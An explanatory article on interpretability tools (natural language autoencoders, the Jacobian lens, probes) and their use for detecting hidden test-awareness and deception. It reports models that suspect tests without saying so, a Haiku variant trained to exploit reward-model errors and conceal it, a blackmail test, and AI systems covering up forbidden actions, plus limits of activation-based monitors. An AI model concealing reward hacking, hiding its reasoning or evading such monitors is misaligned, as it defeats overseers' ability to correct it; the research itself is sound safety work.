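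The most useful result came from investigating why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, in one case before the mention of vodka that might have suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. An oracle would have been harder to use here, because the researchers would have had to think of the right question to ask it.

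### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

The loss only weakly penalises such errors. If the verbaliser often names that chronicle when the activation represents Korean history in general, the reconstructor can learn to associate the name with the general topic, and the false detail then helps the reconstruction. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones.

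Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes more than details, and on claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Both kinds of claim were more often true, but they could show this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way, and the two rules might work less well for them.

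Anthropic mostly wants the method for claims of this second kind, especially the claim that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. To see whether the descriptions track that suspicion, the researchers varied how test-like the situation was. They applied the method to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test questions to sound more natural lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged.

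These comparisons support using the method to compare situations, but its percentages don't estimate how often a model suspects a test. Sampling 50 tokens can easily miss a brief thought. If 1% of the tokens in a response carry the suspicion, the sample has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of including one of them. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the sampled descriptions did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a mention did not always refer to it.

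A final experiment compared a natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder, which uses a feature dictionary. Researchers had used invented documents to teach a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about supposed errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. They had also trained it to exploit these errors and conceal what it was doing. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of this behavior. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, as it had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

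The comparison overstates the gap between the two methods, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained knowledge of the invented documents, while the sparse autoencoder learned only from activations on general text. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but never the reward model. When the agent could search just the pretraining documents, it usually found the fictional paper at once, without needing the descriptions.

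### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens describes activations in single words and doesn't require a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented it in their 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that applies a model's output matrix to a middle layer as if that layer were the last. The logit lens works badly in early layers because the same direction can mean different things at different depths.

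The Jacobian lens first estimates what a middle layer's activations do to the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope gives the change in one entry of the final residual stream for a tiny change in one entry of the activation vector **a**. The researchers compute this table for many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later tokens, and average the results to get one matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every token in the vocabulary is then

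scores = W J **a**

where W is the model's output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens form the description.

Averaging separates what an activation represents from what the model does with it in one text. Suppose a small step along some direction changes the scores for "spider" and "eight" as follows:

| Text | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
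| A story about a web | 0.5 | 0 |
| A list of common fears | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens on a Qwen model by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing that the animal is a spider, so it must work out that step internally. In this question, the direction mainly promotes "eight", but on average it promotes "spider", which is the better label.

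The lens is technically also a dictionary, with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. As with other dictionaries, the researchers look for sums that use only a few of the directions. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens isn't designed to cover everything the layer represents. They find that most of the model's features lie outside these sparse sums.

The content that the lens does cover seems to matter for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The lens has also revealed hidden information in safety tests. In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared at the top of the list, and removing the directions for those words sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it had not done so before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included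 "secretly" and "trick".

A list of words is easy to over-interpret. Every activation vector produces a ranking of words, even if it represents nothing the model could put into words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT most of the time. In roughly the first third of the model the lists are mostly noise, and in the last layers they mainly show the next word. The basic version of the method also cannot label a concept that takes several tokens to write. Even a clear word can be ambiguous. "Fake" could refer to the whole situation, to one document in it or to a character's story, and only a further experiment can determine which.

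### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. The team planned to replace ambitious reverse engineering with direct work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would choose problems where its skills give it an advantage and measure progress by experiment.

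Nanda explained the reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had been influenced partly by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, in which researchers found a usable direction just by subtracting activations on one set of prompts from activations on another. Nanda wants researchers to judge methods by how well they perform on tasks of this kind, which stand in for important safety problems and can be tried on current models. By that standard, a complicated method is justified only if it outperforms a simple one, and sparse autoencoders had failed to do so in the team's own test on harmful requests.

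Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

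Part of the reason is that researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but have had more success translating activations into text. Lindsey also stresses that the need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what those systems were "thinking" at the time.

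Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The two announcements reflect what the teams expect to be useful soon, and are weaker evidence about whether a full decomposition is possible. The Goodfire results on neurons and parameters came out after Google DeepMind's decision, and other groups are still pursuing a full decomposition.

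### Guarantees without a full list

Without a complete list of features to search, a negative result rules out less. If a probe for deception detects nothing, the model may still be deceiving someone in a way that the labelled examples didn't cover. If the verbaliser's description, which is under 500 tokens, doesn't mention deception, the verbaliser may have left it out, or the information about deception may be in the 20–40% of the variance that the reconstruction misses.

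Probes can still provide statistical evidence about known cases. Suppose a probe catches all 300 examples of deception chosen at random from a collection. A probe that missed 1% of such cases would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the true miss rate is probably lower. This estimate applies only to the kind of deception in the collection. It does not limit the miss rate for a new model that deceives differently, or for one whose training has changed the activations that the probe reads.

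This matters to people who want to limit what a system can do before they use it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could set bounds on a model's possible errors, and that the lack of such bounds keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses. A monitor with a known error rate helps set these bounds only while the system receives the kinds of input on which that rate was measured.

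Partial methods also provide no test of their own completeness. With a dictionary or a parameter decomposition, a large error at least shows that something is missing. A natural language autoencoder has a similar error for each activation vector, but not for the claims in its text. A probe has no such error because it measures only one direction in the activation vector.

Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens can still reveal a problem nobody was looking for, as happened with the answers in Russian. Weight-sparse models come closer to a guarantee because an interpreter can trace every connection in a small circuit. However, they are far weaker than the models where a guarantee is needed.
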